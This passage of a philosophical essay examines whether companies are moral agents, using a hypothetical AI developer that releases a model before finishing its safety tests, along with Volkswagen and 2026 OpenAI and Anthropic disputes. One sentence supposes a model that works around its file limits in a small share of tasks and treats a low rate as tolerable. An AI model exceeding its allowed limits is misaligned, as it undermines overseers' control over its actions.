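If the company delays the release, the contract requires it to pay a penalty for each week, but this is only part of what it owes. The penalty may not be enough if the insurer has hired people to start on 1 March, and an early and honest explanation could save the insurer more money than the penalty repays. If the company releases the model instead, it is harder to say who has a claim, since no contract lists the people who relied on the testing policy. The company could publish a list of the unfinished tests, set a date for finishing them, explain publicly why it went ahead, and put money aside for any of the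 insurer's clients whom the fault harms.

In either case, the company should change whatever rule let the sales department sign without checking the test schedule. Changing the rule is probably the best evidence that the company still gives weight to the commitment it broke. It can write an explanation with little effort and treat compensation as an ordinary business expense, but a new rule will also constrain its next contract.

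Williams wrote about regret, which a company may be unable to feel. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, suggests that a group could act weakly and apologise afterwards without the emotions that usually accompany this in people. He also notes the puzzle that we demand such apologies from companies and then find them hard to believe.

### Conflict, weakness and fragmentation

A company that lets down the insurer or the public may be in one of three conditions, which outsiders can easily confuse. In a *conflict*, two obligations call for different actions, and the company may be fully unified while it decides between them. *Weakness of will* is a failure to carry out the decision, as when the board decides to wait but the company releases the model on 1 March anyway. In *fragmentation*, the company as a whole makes no decision. The safety team plans for a May release and the sales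 department for a March one, and nobody has the job of choosing between them.

Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual* (2003), defines akrasia, or weakness of will, broadly. An agent is akratic if it fails to respond as its own beliefs, desires, judgements or intentions require, even though conditions are normal and the response is feasible. Conditions are not normal when the agent suffers from an ineradicable compulsion or faces an overpowering threat. A company would therefore not be akratic if armed men forced its engineers to release a model, but an investor's complaints to the board would not excuse the release.

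Pettit argues that a group can be akratic, or weak-willed, only if it is integrated enough to hold a judgement of its own, which it can then fail to follow. Mere collections of people do not meet this condition, and neither do groups that only add up their members' views. By the same reasoning, a fragmented company cannot be weak-willed about the release, because it never reached a judgement of its own.

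Silver reports an argument that integrated groups can be weak because members who oppose what the procedure has decided may refuse, for admirable reasons, to play their parts. Suppose the committee approves the release although B and C are against it. If B and C quietly fail to prepare the servers, the company fails to do what it decided, even though their consciences are clear.

Silver thinks this case is too narrow, and he is not sure it is weakness, since staff who act on their own motives may simply have gone rogue. He also says that Pettit's definition might include compulsive behaviour, although Pettit's condition about normal functioning excludes at least the compulsions that an agent cannot get rid of. The objection about rogue staff is harder to answer, because it is odd to say that the *company* lacked willpower if B and C sabotage the release.

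Silver thinks corporate weakness usually comes from habit. Executives adopt a new plan, but everyone else keeps acting for the reasons that once justified the old routine. He imagines a furniture company called Chairs 4 All, which declares that diversity in hiring is among its highest priorities. Seven years later it has not improved on any measure, and an audit finds it less diverse than 90% of comparable firms. Some managers may be prejudiced, but the company has also failed to change how it hires. An AI company could fail in the same way if its deployment system releases every model on the contract date by default, and the board votes to wait without telling anyone to cancel the release.

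French thought that companies were less prone to weakness than people, because their designers can build in rules to prevent it. Silver replies that few companies have been designed that well. His example is a simplified version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company adopts a policy of meeting the legal standard and then cheats on the tests because cheating is easier.

Outsiders may struggle to tell weakness from insincerity. A company that announced a delay but never gave the safety team time or staff to run the tests probably never meant to wait. Silver suggests checking whether the company usually does what it says and whether the lapse departs from the strategy its conduct has shown. A convenient lapse looks like weakness if the company has a good record, but more like a plan if every delay it announces ends on the contract date.

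How a company responds when a failure comes to light helps show whether it is weak or fragmented. Suppose it releases the model on 1 March and the safety team objects the next day. If the company is merely weak, someone with authority treats the release as a mistake, withdraws the model if that is still possible, and finds out who should have cancelled the release. If it is fragmented, the sales department says it kept its contract, the safety team says it never approved the release, and both go back to work without resolving the conflict.

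One of the two conditions can gradually become the other. Pettit describes akrasia as a failure to achieve the unity that an agent claims when it presents itself as an agent. An agent can fail in this way once and still have a working will. But if the company overrides its own judgement at every release, and nobody corrects it, there is less and less reason to call the judgement the company's.

### Whether unity by degrees leaves a line for blame

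If a company can be more or less unified, it is hard to say how unified it must be before blaming it is fair. It may be well coordinated on pricing but not on safety, and its coordination may change from month to month. The answer "to some extent" will not much help a regulator who wants to know whether the company did wrong.

Rovane replies that responsibility depends on a commitment to being rational, which an agent can have even when it falls far short of being rational. Someone who acts against her own best judgement is still answerable, because the commitment gives her a standard by which she can criticise herself and accept criticism from others. A company that panics and breaks its testing policy can therefore bear full blame, as long as it is an agent that accepts it should have done better.

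This view doesn't quite remove the difficulty, because a company's commitment to resolving its conflicts can also be partial. A board may be committed to careful deliberation only in good quarters. Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient can decide about treatment, and they handle it by assessing one decision at a time. A confused patient may be able to consent to a blood test but not to brain surgery.

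The same approach works for a company. For model releases, one can ask whether somebody is responsible for reaching a judgement for the whole company, whether that person sees both the test results and the contract, and whether the company acts on the judgement or corrects itself when it hasn't. If so, it is fair to blame the company for a bad release even if its other departments are in chaos. Some companies will be borderline cases, as some teenagers are, but that doesn't make the clear cases doubtful. If a law needs a sharp line, lawmakers will have to draw it partly for convenience.

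### Whether a company could escape blame by staying divided

Rovane's account also seems to give companies a reason to stay divided. If only a unified company can bear blame, a cynical chief executive might keep the safety team and the sales department apart so that the company never reaches an overall judgement it could be accused of ignoring.

But such a plan takes some unity to carry out, because someone has to decide which reports the board will not see, and others have to follow that decision from one release to the next. If the board adopts the arrangement, the company has deliberated about how to avoid deliberating, and it can answer for that choice. Silver similarly allows that a firm may be responsible for employees it did not control, if it neglected a duty of self-control or brought about its own moral incapacity. People likewise hold a drunk driver responsible even if he could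 not steer by the time he hit someone, because he could have refused the drinks.

A company that does business under one name has also claimed to be one agent. It asked the insurer to rely on a contract and the public to rely on a policy. On Pettit's account of akrasia, an agent that falls short of a unity it has claimed has failed, so the company can hardly offer its disunity as an excuse. But claiming to be an agent does not make something an agent. If a fraudster signs letters for a firm that doesn't exist, the blame falls on the fraudster.

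If the company is several agents, the insurer can still blame the sales department for promising a date without asking about the tests, and perhaps the safety team for knowing about the contract and keeping quiet. But where the company does function as one agent, Rovane would object to blaming only its departments or members. Members who resign to avoid sharing the blame often leave the group intact and able to keep acting badly, and blaming individuals for their contributions can overlook the agent that made the choice.

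The hardest case for her account is a company that became divided without anyone intending it. It grew quickly, each department found its own customers and built its own tools, and nobody ever compared the contract with the test schedule. There may then be no company-wide agent to blame on the question of release. But the founders and directors still took money and made promises in the company's name, and they had the power to give someone the job of deciding for the whole company. They had a duty to use that power even if the company was not yet an agent.

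## The view that only the people in a company are moral agents

When a company becomes divided by accident, its founders and directors may be to blame for a bad release even though the company is not. Individualists think that no company is ever to blame, though the people in it may be. They can accept that companies sign contracts, follow procedures and lose lawsuits, but most argue that a company lacks something every moral agent needs, such as a body, a will of its own or a capacity for guilt. In a 2023 essay, Alan Strudler accepts that groups can be agents but argues that when a large company seems to have done wrong, the guilty agent is not the company.

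### Where a corporate act begins

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez gave the argument its best-known form. Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, holds that responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to the agent in whom the act "originates". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible for a deliberate act only if the act originates in that agent.
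2. An act originates in an agent only if that agent forms the intention to bring it about, and carries out the intention by moving a body that it directly controls. (This is the contested premise.)
3. A company, considered apart from its members, has no mind in which to form an intention.
4. A company has no body that it directly controls.
5. So no act originates in a company, and no company is morally responsible for a deliberate act.
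6. Corporate acts originate in the human beings who plan them and carry them out, so those human beings are responsible.

Direct control is the kind people have over their own arms. A director who favours the release can raise her hand by deciding to. The company can't move the engineer's fingers that way, and has to order, persuade or pay her.

Defenders of corporate agency also dispute the third premise, but the argument works without it. The second premise requires both a mind and a body, and nobody thinks that a company has a body. To answer Velasquez, a critic therefore has to show that an agent can be responsible without moving anything directly, and it isn't enough to show that the release committee has judgements of its own.

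A person can be to blame for what she does through someone else. A woman who pays a man to burn down her shop, for example, is to blame for the fire, although he lit the match. Velasquez can reply that she moved her own hand when she paid him, whereas a company never moves a body of its own. But that movement seems to matter only because it gave her control over whether the shop burned. If so, the company may have control too, in the way Pettit described, by making it almost certain that somebody will release the model. Velasquez needs a reason why control must be direct, and defining "originates" to require direct control does not provide one.

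His second argument is that anything morally responsible for a wrong is liable to blame and punishment, but nobody can punish a company without hurting its members, some of whom may be innocent. This is a serious objection to fining companies, but it is less convincing as proof that they do no wrong. A prison sentence also hurts the prisoner's children, and that doesn't show that the prisoner was innocent.

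### Whether the members force the company to act

Velasquez later defended his conclusion without the premise about bodies. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) assume for the sake of argument that companies have beliefs, intentions and even feelings. They argue that a company would still almost never be to blame, whether or not its members were.

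Suppose first that the members who brought about a bad act are to blame for it. The company could act only through them and got its intentions from them, so it could not have done otherwise. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a woman whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that she has to commit a crime. They think the company has the same excuse she does.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The neuroscientist is a stranger who overrides a will the victim already had, but a company has no earlier will for its members to override, because whatever will it has consists in their organised activity. The company also controls its directors, who work under rules that they did not all write.

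Pettit thinks that when no member of a company is to blame, the company itself may have to bear the blame that would otherwise fall on nobody. Bhargava and Velasquez respond with the example of a museum where someone has sprayed the word "ugly" on a Mondrian. Thousands of visitors are in the building, and all of them are capable of moral responsibility, but that is no reason to blame any particular visitor. In the same way, they argue, a company should not be blamed for an oil spill just because it is nearby and capable of moral responsibility.

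Even a guilty intention is not enough unless it leads to the act in the right way. In another of their examples, a Mafia don plans to murder a man named Sollozo at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms picks up what he takes for a toy gun and shoots Sollozo dead. The don wanted Sollozo dead, but he did not commit the murder. Likewise, a company may intend a harm and a member may cause it without the company having done it.

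French's recognition rules supply at least part of the missing link between a member's act and the company, by tying the act to the company's decision. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what their opponents would say if a foreign government's mole had caused BP's oil spill. On French's account, the mole's act would not count as BP's.

Bhargava and Velasquez also demand an account of excuses. People sometimes do bad things without being to blame, because others have tricked or coerced them, so a theory that treats companies as moral agents must say when a company is excused in the same way. They accept that a group has an excuse if kidnappers threaten to kill one of its members unless it does something wrong, but in that case the members' own attitudes explain the group's choice. They want an example in which a group has an excuse and its attitudes differ from its members', and they say none comes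 easily to mind.

The release committee, which approved a release that two of its three members opposed, can provide one. Suppose an outside laboratory had forged the test results, and the company had checked them as carefully as anyone could expect. The company would have released a dangerous model, but it would have an excuse, because it could not reasonably have discovered the forgery. So the demand is fair, but defenders of corporate agency can meet it.

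### Which people make up the company

Strudler thinks these disputes about minds could go on for a very long time, so he asks instead which people a company is made of if it is a group agent. The voting argument may show that a committee has its own judgement, but not that this judgement belongs to the whole company.

Strudler first considers the view that a company is made up of its managers. If so, he argues, someone who has already blamed the managers adds nothing by blaming the company. The company can be a further culprit only if it also includes the ordinary staff. He then argues that most of the staff have no connection with the wrongdoing that could make them part of the agent that did it.

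His main example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Management had engineers develop "defeat devices" that switched on during emissions tests and made diesel cars look less polluting than they were. The people involved were acting in their official roles, not as rogues. But the great majority of Volkswagen's employees were fitting windshields, cleaning floors or serving lunch, and those behind the scheme hid it from them.

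Strudler compares subordinates in a large company to the crew of a captured ship. Three pirates have enslaved the crew. The pirates agree among themselves to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The three pirates may well be a group agent, but it would be absurd to say that everyone on board turned the ship, since the crew neither knew of the decision nor authorised it. Strudler grants that a company is not a slave ship. He thinks large companies resemble one only in that those in charge rarely consult or inform their subordinates about important choices.

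Strudler examines three proposals about what could make ordinary employees part of the agent. Pettit appeals to their commitment, since they accept that certain people speak for the company and undertake to live up to what those people say. Strudler answers that employees undertake very little. An electrician at Volkswagen accepts orders about wiring, but she was not hired to serve lunch, let alone to stand behind a fraud. Even when wrongdoing is open, staying in the job is not the same as endorsing it. Someone may work for an arms manufacturer because she desperately needs the pay, and spend her weekends protesting against its exports.

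French appeals to a company's chart of positions and its policies to show that it is an agent. Strudler imagines drawing up a chart that includes himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that allows him to commit crimes, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The chart plainly does not make his reader and Johnson part of an agent that painted the graffiti. French would reply that real companies employ the people on their charts, so Strudler introduces Gustav, who trims trees as a Volkswagen employee. Volkswagen then dismisses him and hires his new firm to trim the same trees. It seems arbitrary to count the trimming as Volkswagen's act before the change but not after it.

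The third proposal comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who divides an organisation into a kernel and a penumbra. People in the kernel set the rules and want the organisation to follow them. People in the penumbra go along with the rules for reasons the kernel gives them, such as a wage, and cooperate with the organisation's procedures. Strudler finds this plausible for managers. A marketing manager negotiates her budget, learns about new products and has a say in how the firm works. A worker who installs car seats does none of this. He may ring human resources about his benefits, but if that made him part of the agent, then Gustav, who has to ring security to get through the gate, would be part of it too.

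Strudler concludes that Volkswagen's wrongdoers were a group of managers and the engineers they enlisted. That group may have been an agent, but it was not Volkswagen.

### What Strudler's argument leaves standing

Blaming the company may add something to blaming its managers. Suppose every manager who took part in the emissions scheme has left. Their successors did nothing wrong, but somebody still has to answer to the owners of the cars. If the company did wrong, it is clear why the successors must deal with it. Strudler can reply that a company's money may pay for its managers' wrongs without the company being guilty, because shareholders accepted that risk when they invested. That explains the compensation, but it doesn't as easily explain the apology that customers also expect.

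His other claim, that the workers took no part, is harder to answer. Pettit requires members only to acquiesce, and the seat installer acquiesces in his own work, but he can't acquiesce in a plan he has never heard of. A defender could reply, drawing on French's warning about blaming groups, that someone can belong to a company that did wrong without sharing any of its guilt. This reply is better than comparing the installer to a thief's feet, which are part of the thief even though they take no part in planning a burglary, because the installer has a reputation to lose and feet don't.

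This still leaves the problem of Gustav, which is that nobody can say exactly who belongs. That may not matter, since mountains exist even though it is often unclear where they end. Strudler does establish that the people who reason and decide in a large company's name are usually a small part of it. A defender of corporate agency could accept this and say that the company acts through a governing body whose members change, much as a state acts through its government.

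### An AI company with three divisions

Strudler expects a very large firm to contain several group agents, one for each centre of power, possibly including accounting and research. An AI company with separate safety, product and policy divisions could contain at least three. The people in each division would plan together, negotiate with the other divisions and help to set their own rules. Volkswagen's managers looked like an agent because they did these things.

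Suppose the policy division wrote the published testing policy, the safety division designed the tests, and the product division signed the insurer's contract. On Strudler's account, the group that made the promise to the public may have had no power to stop a release, while the group with that power promised the public nothing. When the company releases the model on 1 March, it is unclear whether anyone has broken a promise. The policy division may have done wrong by promising what it couldn't deliver, and the product division by ignoring a policy it knew about, but these wrongs are different from breaking a promise.

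If, however, the heads of the three divisions meet in a release committee that can bind them all, they form another group agent, which knows about both the policy and the contract and can choose between them. On Strudler's view, we could blame this committee but not call it the company, because most of the staff have no part in it.

Contractors raise Gustav's problem again. If the safety team's best tester leaves to start her own firm, and the company hires that firm to run the same tests, her findings may matter as much to the release as before. Whether she is part of the agent depends less on her contract than on whether she still has a say in what the results mean for the release.

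How well the comparison with Volkswagen fits an AI developer depends on how the developer is run. Researchers who debate a release before it happens are more like Strudler's marketing manager than his seat installer. Strudler allows for such firms, but says that a minority of corporate democracies would not undermine his general claim. He considers whether Volkswagen was one, because German law gives workers a voice in running their companies. He doubts that this gives them much influence, but treats the question as empirical.

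### Guilt and consciousness

Amy Sepinwall, of the Wharton School, is willing to suppose that a company is a moral agent, but she argues that it would still be the wrong kind of thing to blame. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* sets out her argument: we can blame only those who can experience guilt, guilt requires feelings, and companies have no feelings. An article in INSEAD Knowledge supports the first step on the grounds that making the wrongdoer feel bad may be a large part of what blaming is for. A letter denouncing the AI company may make its chief executive feel bad, but on this view the company itself feels nothing.

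Shoemaker (2019) argues in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that companies have the features needed to produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities needed to be the target of angry blame. He thinks the only way to resolve this paradox is to accept that there are several kinds of responsibility. A company could then be responsible in one way and not in another.

Other sceptics think the missing capacity rules out moral agency altogether. David Rönnegard, who calls corporate moral agency a fallacy in the title of his 2015 book, has argued that a company's lack of autonomy is enough to show that it isn't a moral agent. Strudler places him with Velasquez and Sepinwall among those who think companies lack the mental states an agent needs.

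*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* makes a similar case using comparisons. A chess computer can be said to intend a reply to an opening move, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" the tree into blossoming as if it were spring. Neither is a moral agent, so having intentions in this thin sense isn't enough for moral agency. Adding logical consistency doesn't help, because the chess computer has that too. Building in moral rules wouldn't be enough either, because a robot that always followed its makers' moral code would not be regulating its own conduct or be aware of itself.

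Kendy Hess, in "Does the Machine Need a Ghost?" (2018), replies that a company can be a moral agent in Kant's sense without being conscious. For Kant, a moral agent must act on principles that it could will everyone to follow, and must give itself those principles rather than merely receive them. Hess argues that a well-organised company can do both.

The testing policy shows what she might have in mind. The board could adopt the policy because it wants every AI developer to test its models in the same way. It could later decide that the policy was too weak and bind itself to a stricter one. It can also break the policy and treat this as a fault to put right. The robot can do none of these things, because its code only describes what it will do. The comparison with the robot therefore fails for companies that set and enforce their own standards, but it holds for a company with a policy that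 nobody consults.

The demand for consciousness is harder to satisfy. Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling, although an unusual one that reason produces. A sceptic can say that a company has no respect even if it acts exactly as respect would require. Hess has to treat respect as a way of governing one's conduct. Whether that captures everything important about respect is a dispute about minds in general, which the structure of companies won't settle.

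### Whether a company can do without the feeling

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, respond to the argument about guilt. They accept that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation, and that these must be the company's own and not just its employees'. They argue that a company can meet this requirement because it can have states that function as guilt and indignation do in a person.

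Guilt keeps people thinking about what they did and makes them want to own up, repair the damage and avoid doing it again, even when nobody is watching. An AI company could have something that works the same way. After a bad release, it might keep the matter on the board's agenda until the insurer's clients have received their compensation, disclose a second fault that no outsider had noticed, and give the safety team power over the next release date. If the company stops doing such things as soon as newspapers lose interest, what it had was more like embarrassment.

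Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, goes further and argues that companies really are emotional entities. Björnsson and Hess's reply needs only the weaker claim that what guilt does matters more to moral agency than how it feels.

An apology by a Mitsubishi company is a test case for the view that only the people in a company are moral agents. *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* (LeBar, 2019) describes how the company forced American prisoners of war to work in a copper mine in 1944 and 1945, in terrible conditions with two hours of heat a day. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered a general apology to prisoners of war and others, and many of the former prisoners present turned their backs and walked out. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met privately with one survivor, James Murphy, bowed to him and apologised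 for specific wrongs, including the lack of food and medical care. Murphy said he had not expected "so much feeling".

LeBar points out that it was the seven executives who had the feeling. One of them spoke of a pained sense of responsibility "as a fellow human being", which one would not expect a company to say. The meeting took place about seventy years after the wrong, and the executives were not confessing to anything they had done themselves, so it is natural to say that Mitsubishi was apologising through them. But if the feeling made the apology worth having, the company depended on its executives to supply it.

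LeBar does not think one case can decide the matter, and he is probably right. Murphy may have valued the feeling as evidence that Mitsubishi meant what it said. If so, other evidence might have been enough, such as opening its archives or paying survivors. Or he may have wanted someone to be sorry, in which case no policy could have taken the place of the executives. People probably want both from an apology. Sepinwall is right about the kind of blame that aims to make the wrongdoer suffer. But an organisation that feels nothing can still respond when a regulator demands an explanation and a change of conduct.

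### Restating talk about companies

According to Strudler's summary of a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, there is no theoretical reason to suppose that a corporate agent exists beyond a company's individual members. On this view, any true statement about a company's mind can be restated as a claim about individuals in their roles.

The discursive dilemma refutes the simplest restatement, which equates a committee's judgement with that of most of its members. An individualist can instead say that the members have accepted a rule under which their votes on risk and safeguards settle the question of release, that those votes have come out in favour, and that people in certain jobs will now act on the result. This longer restatement is clumsy, but it mentions only people, their attitudes and the rules they follow, and the dilemma does not refute it.

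Realists about corporate agency reply that a company's policy can outlast everyone who made it. Suppose the five people who wrote the testing policy leave, and after ten years every other employee has left too. The policy may still determine which models the company releases. If the company were just its people, it is hard to see how the company could have kept the same policy throughout.

Bhargava and Velasquez suggest an answer by contrasting a company with an AI system that approves mortgages. A racist programmer builds the system and later gives up his racism, but the system goes on discriminating. They argue that if every member of a racist group gave up racism, the group would change, because its members would begin to remove its racist policies. A company's policy therefore survives only while the people in the company keep it going.

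The word "begin" is a concession, because it implies an earlier period when the company's policy reflects nobody's present beliefs. A lender's staff may have no prejudice and still apply an old scoring rule that discriminates, because none of them has yet found out what the rule does. Silver's furniture company had a similar problem when its priorities changed but its hiring did not.

Ludwig's position is compatible with changes of staff. When people say that the president has lived in the White House since 1800, they mean that each holder of the office has lived there in turn. "The company has kept its testing policy for ten years" could likewise mean that whoever held certain jobs applied the policy and passed it on. Although the change of staff shows that a company is not identical with its present employees, it doesn't show that there is an agent over and above all the people who have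 held its offices.

But a successful restatement doesn't show that there is no corporate agent either. Everything we say about a wave could in principle be restated in terms of water molecules, and we are still right to believe in waves. Ludwig's argument can remove one reason for believing in corporate agents, namely that we have no other way to describe what companies do. The case for them then depends more on List's argument that social scientists need group agents to *explain* what organisations do. That need is practical as well as logical, since a very long restatement may be true and explain very little.

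### The arguments that depend on division

Imagine an AI company without internal conflict. The safety team has finished its tests, the sales department has promised nothing that clashes with them, and all the staff support the release date. The company still has no body or feelings, its intentions still come from its members, and an individualist could still redescribe everything it does as the work of people in roles. So if Velasquez, Sepinwall, Rönnegard or Ludwig is right about companies, that view applies to this one too.

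The arguments that only the people in a company are moral agents concern whether a company can be a moral agent at all, so they don't support the claim that conflict divides a company into several agents. Someone who accepts these arguments has no need to ask how unified the company is.

Strudler's argument has two parts, which differ in whether they require conflict. The first is that most employees take no part in the decisions for which people blame the company. This could be true without conflict, because the crew of the pirate ship could be content to sail south. This part depends on employees being uninformed and excluded, so it would be weaker in a company that told its staff about important decisions and let them help make them.

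The second part is that a large firm may contain several centres of power, each an agent in its own right. Only this part bears directly on whether the firm is one agent. Even if three divisions never argue, because each signs its own contracts and sets its own release dates, they may be three agents whose plans have not yet conflicted.

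## The view that a company is a coalition without settled goals

If a company's divisions are separate agents, they have to make deals when their plans conflict. James March and Richard Cyert argued that a company's goals are the terms of such deals. March set out the idea in "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962), and he and Cyert developed it in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963).

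Cyert and March rejected the view, common in law and economics, that a company behaves like a single entrepreneur who rationally maximises profit. Legal attempts to control companies long relied on this assumption, according to *Seeing the elephant*, an article on organisation theory and corporate moral agency. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Cyert and March's alternative: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not".

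### Goals as bargains

Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition of everyone whose cooperation it needs, including managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and even regulators. Each group wants something in return. March denied that an executive could end the conflict among these groups by paying everyone off and getting them to agree on some higher goal, and he called the executive "a political broker".

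The groups bargain largely over what the firm will do. Cyert and March called whatever a group gets for joining a coalition a "side payment", and they thought that many side payments are promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The promise both rewards the dean's supporters and determines what the school will try to achieve.

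Suppose the AI company's chief executive published its testing policy a year ago to keep three senior safety researchers who had offers from a rival. The sales department went along because she doubled its budget the same week. Neither group adopted the other's aims, and the only available account of what the company wanted was a list of promises.

A company in this position still has goals from day to day. Bargains produce budgets, job descriptions and precedents, and Cyert and March thought these keep a firm fairly stable because people rarely reopen them. But the terms of a bargain reflect who had power when it was made. If the rival stops hiring, the researchers lose their leverage over the chief executive, and the policy loses its main support. Cyert and March therefore offer an alternative to List's explanation of what organisations do, one that predicts a company's conduct from the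 strength of its internal groups.

A policy that began as a bargain can still bind. Parties in a parliament trade votes to pass a law, and the law applies to all of them even after their coalition breaks up. So a defender of corporate agency can accept this account of the testing policy and ask whether the company follows the policy once the researchers can no longer insist on it.

### How a company lives with its conflicts

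Cyert and March thought that firms keep their conflicts in check without settling them, and called this "quasi-resolution". *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in their tradition, quotes their remark that a firm's procedures do not reduce its goals to a common measure "or even make them internally consistent".

One such procedure is to let each department solve only its own problem. The safety team works out how many weeks the tests need, the sales department how to keep the insurer, and the finance department how to pay for the next training run. Each answer may be sensible, but nobody has the job of checking whether the company can act on all three.

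Separating units in conflict can work well if their problems are separate. *Content and process* describes a study of Motorola by Joseph and Wilson (2018), in which a division with an older technology saw a new one as a threat, while head office and the new technology's own division saw an opportunity. Separating the two divisions turned a destructive conflict into useful competition. An AI company can't separate its safety team from its sales department as easily, because the safety team is testing a model that the sales department has already sold.

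Departments also look for acceptable results rather than the best possible ones. The safety team might accept a model that works around its file limits in fewer than one task in a thousand, and the finance department might accept any quarter in which revenue doesn't fall. Meeting several minimum standards at once is easier than maximising several things at once. But people set these standards partly by past results. If the last two models worked around their limits once in five hundred tasks, that rate may come to seem normal.

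A company can also attend to its goals in turn. Cyert and March compared the firm to a political organisation that is under pressure to go both left and right, and does first one and then the other. The AI company might pursue revenue until the quarter ends on 31 March and then turn to the tests, so that nobody has to weigh one against the other. According to *Content and process*, Greve (2008) found that firms respond to poor results on a less important goal only when they are doing well on a more important one. A company that puts revenue first would then attend to its tests only in quarters when revenue is good.

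Profit does not always come first. Gaba and Greve (2019) found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety records when their profits were low, apparently because an accident could put a weak airline out of business. An AI company's board might likewise take the fault more seriously in a bad year. But taking turns is a problem when an action can do harm before the company corrects it. For example, a model released in March can harm the insurer's clients before April.

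Spare resources, which organisation theorists call "slack", make this easier. If the company has spare testers, it can finish the tests by February, and if it has spare cash, it can pay the penalty. The January hiring freeze removed this slack, so the board had to face a disagreement that nobody had noticed before. A rich company may therefore look united while its disagreements remain unresolved.

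Cyert and March also expected departments to slant the information they pass on, and the recipients to allow for the slant. If the board routinely cuts the safety team's estimates by a third, a team that needs eight weeks and asks for eight gets a little over five.

None of these procedures requires anyone to judge what would be best, all things considered. A company that relied only on them would not be an agent in Rovane's sense, even if it were peaceful.

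### Talk, decisions and actions

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson described another way to cope with incompatible demands. An organisation needs support from people who want different things, and it can satisfy some of them with talk, others with formal decisions and others with actions. Brunsson argued that under conflicting demands, talking about something or deciding to do it can make an organisation less likely to do it, although we normally expect the opposite. For example, a strong safety statement satisfies the people who were demanding safety, so they stop pressing and the company can release its model more easily.

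Suppose the AI company writes to the regulator on 21 February that it will never release a model it doesn't understand. The board resolves to complete the tests "as a priority", but the engineers release the model on 1 March because that is the date in their schedule. The regulator, reassured by the letter, has put off its inspection until May. Nobody need have lied, since different people wrote the letter, passed the resolution and released the model. This is worse than the case of Silver's furniture company, which failed to live up to its priorities out of habit, because the AI company's letter made it easier for the company to do the opposite of what it said.

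One test of Brunsson's idea is whether pressure eases after a statement. A 2026 dispute at OpenAI offers a partial test. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", even as OpenAI's executives call for federal safety rules. In May, employees pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain the company's connection to the group.

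OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June, says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the statement reassured some employees but left out Lehane's part in setting up Leading the Future. The head of an affiliated organisation told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future denies that it or its affiliates ever received money from OpenAI.

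The reassurance did not last. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 1 October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, because the matter had become "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits pressure from staff. So Brunsson's account fits June better than September. A public statement can relieve pressure, but critics can also hold the company to it.

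This may not have been corporate hypocrisy. If Brockman's gift was purely personal, as OpenAI maintains, the gap was between the company and its president, not between what the company said and what it did. That distinction is harder to accept because he also signed a White House safety accord on OpenAI's behalf. Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework for AI.

A company can also give different audiences different messages without hypocrisy. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June and, three days later, said in an essay that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development. Investors and safety campaigners each got something they wanted, but a company can raise money and, without contradicting itself, ask for a rule that would slow both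 it and all its competitors.

### Whether a company needs a single objective

Michael Jensen, a financial economist, thought a firm with several objectives can't act purposefully. In "Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function" (2002), he pointed out that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A manager who must maximise both profit and market share doesn't know what to do when a lower price would raise market share but reduce profit. Jensen wanted managers to maximise the long-run market value of the firm. He also warned that making managers answer to every group leaves them unaccountable, because they can defend almost any decision by naming a group that gained from it.

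The AI company seems to face this difficulty, since another week of testing reduces both risk and revenue. A board instructed to maximise both safety and revenue would not know from that instruction when to stop testing.

Herbert Simon, March's earlier co-author, had in effect already replied in "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964). He argued that a decision usually has to satisfy a set of requirements, and that it makes more sense to call the whole set the goal than any one requirement. When someone looks for the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional standards, the standards shape the diet as much as the price does, even though we can call cheapness the goal and nutrition a constraint.

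Suppose the board has three requirements, in order of priority. The company must complete the listed tests before it releases a model, it must keep six months' cash in reserve, and the insurer must be able to start work on 1 March. The board has four options.

| Option | Tests complete before release? | Six months' cash? | Insurer starts on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the new model on 1 March | No | Yes | Yes |
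| Supply last year's model until the tests are complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply nothing until the tests are complete | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancel the contract | Yes | No | No |

Supplying last year's model meets every requirement, so the board can choose it without ranking anything. If the insurer refuses that model, no remaining option meets all three requirements, so the board has to apply them in order of priority. The first rules out an immediate release, and the second rules out cancelling the contract. The company should therefore supply nothing until the tests are complete, a conclusion the board can reach without deciding how many dollars a week of testing is worth.

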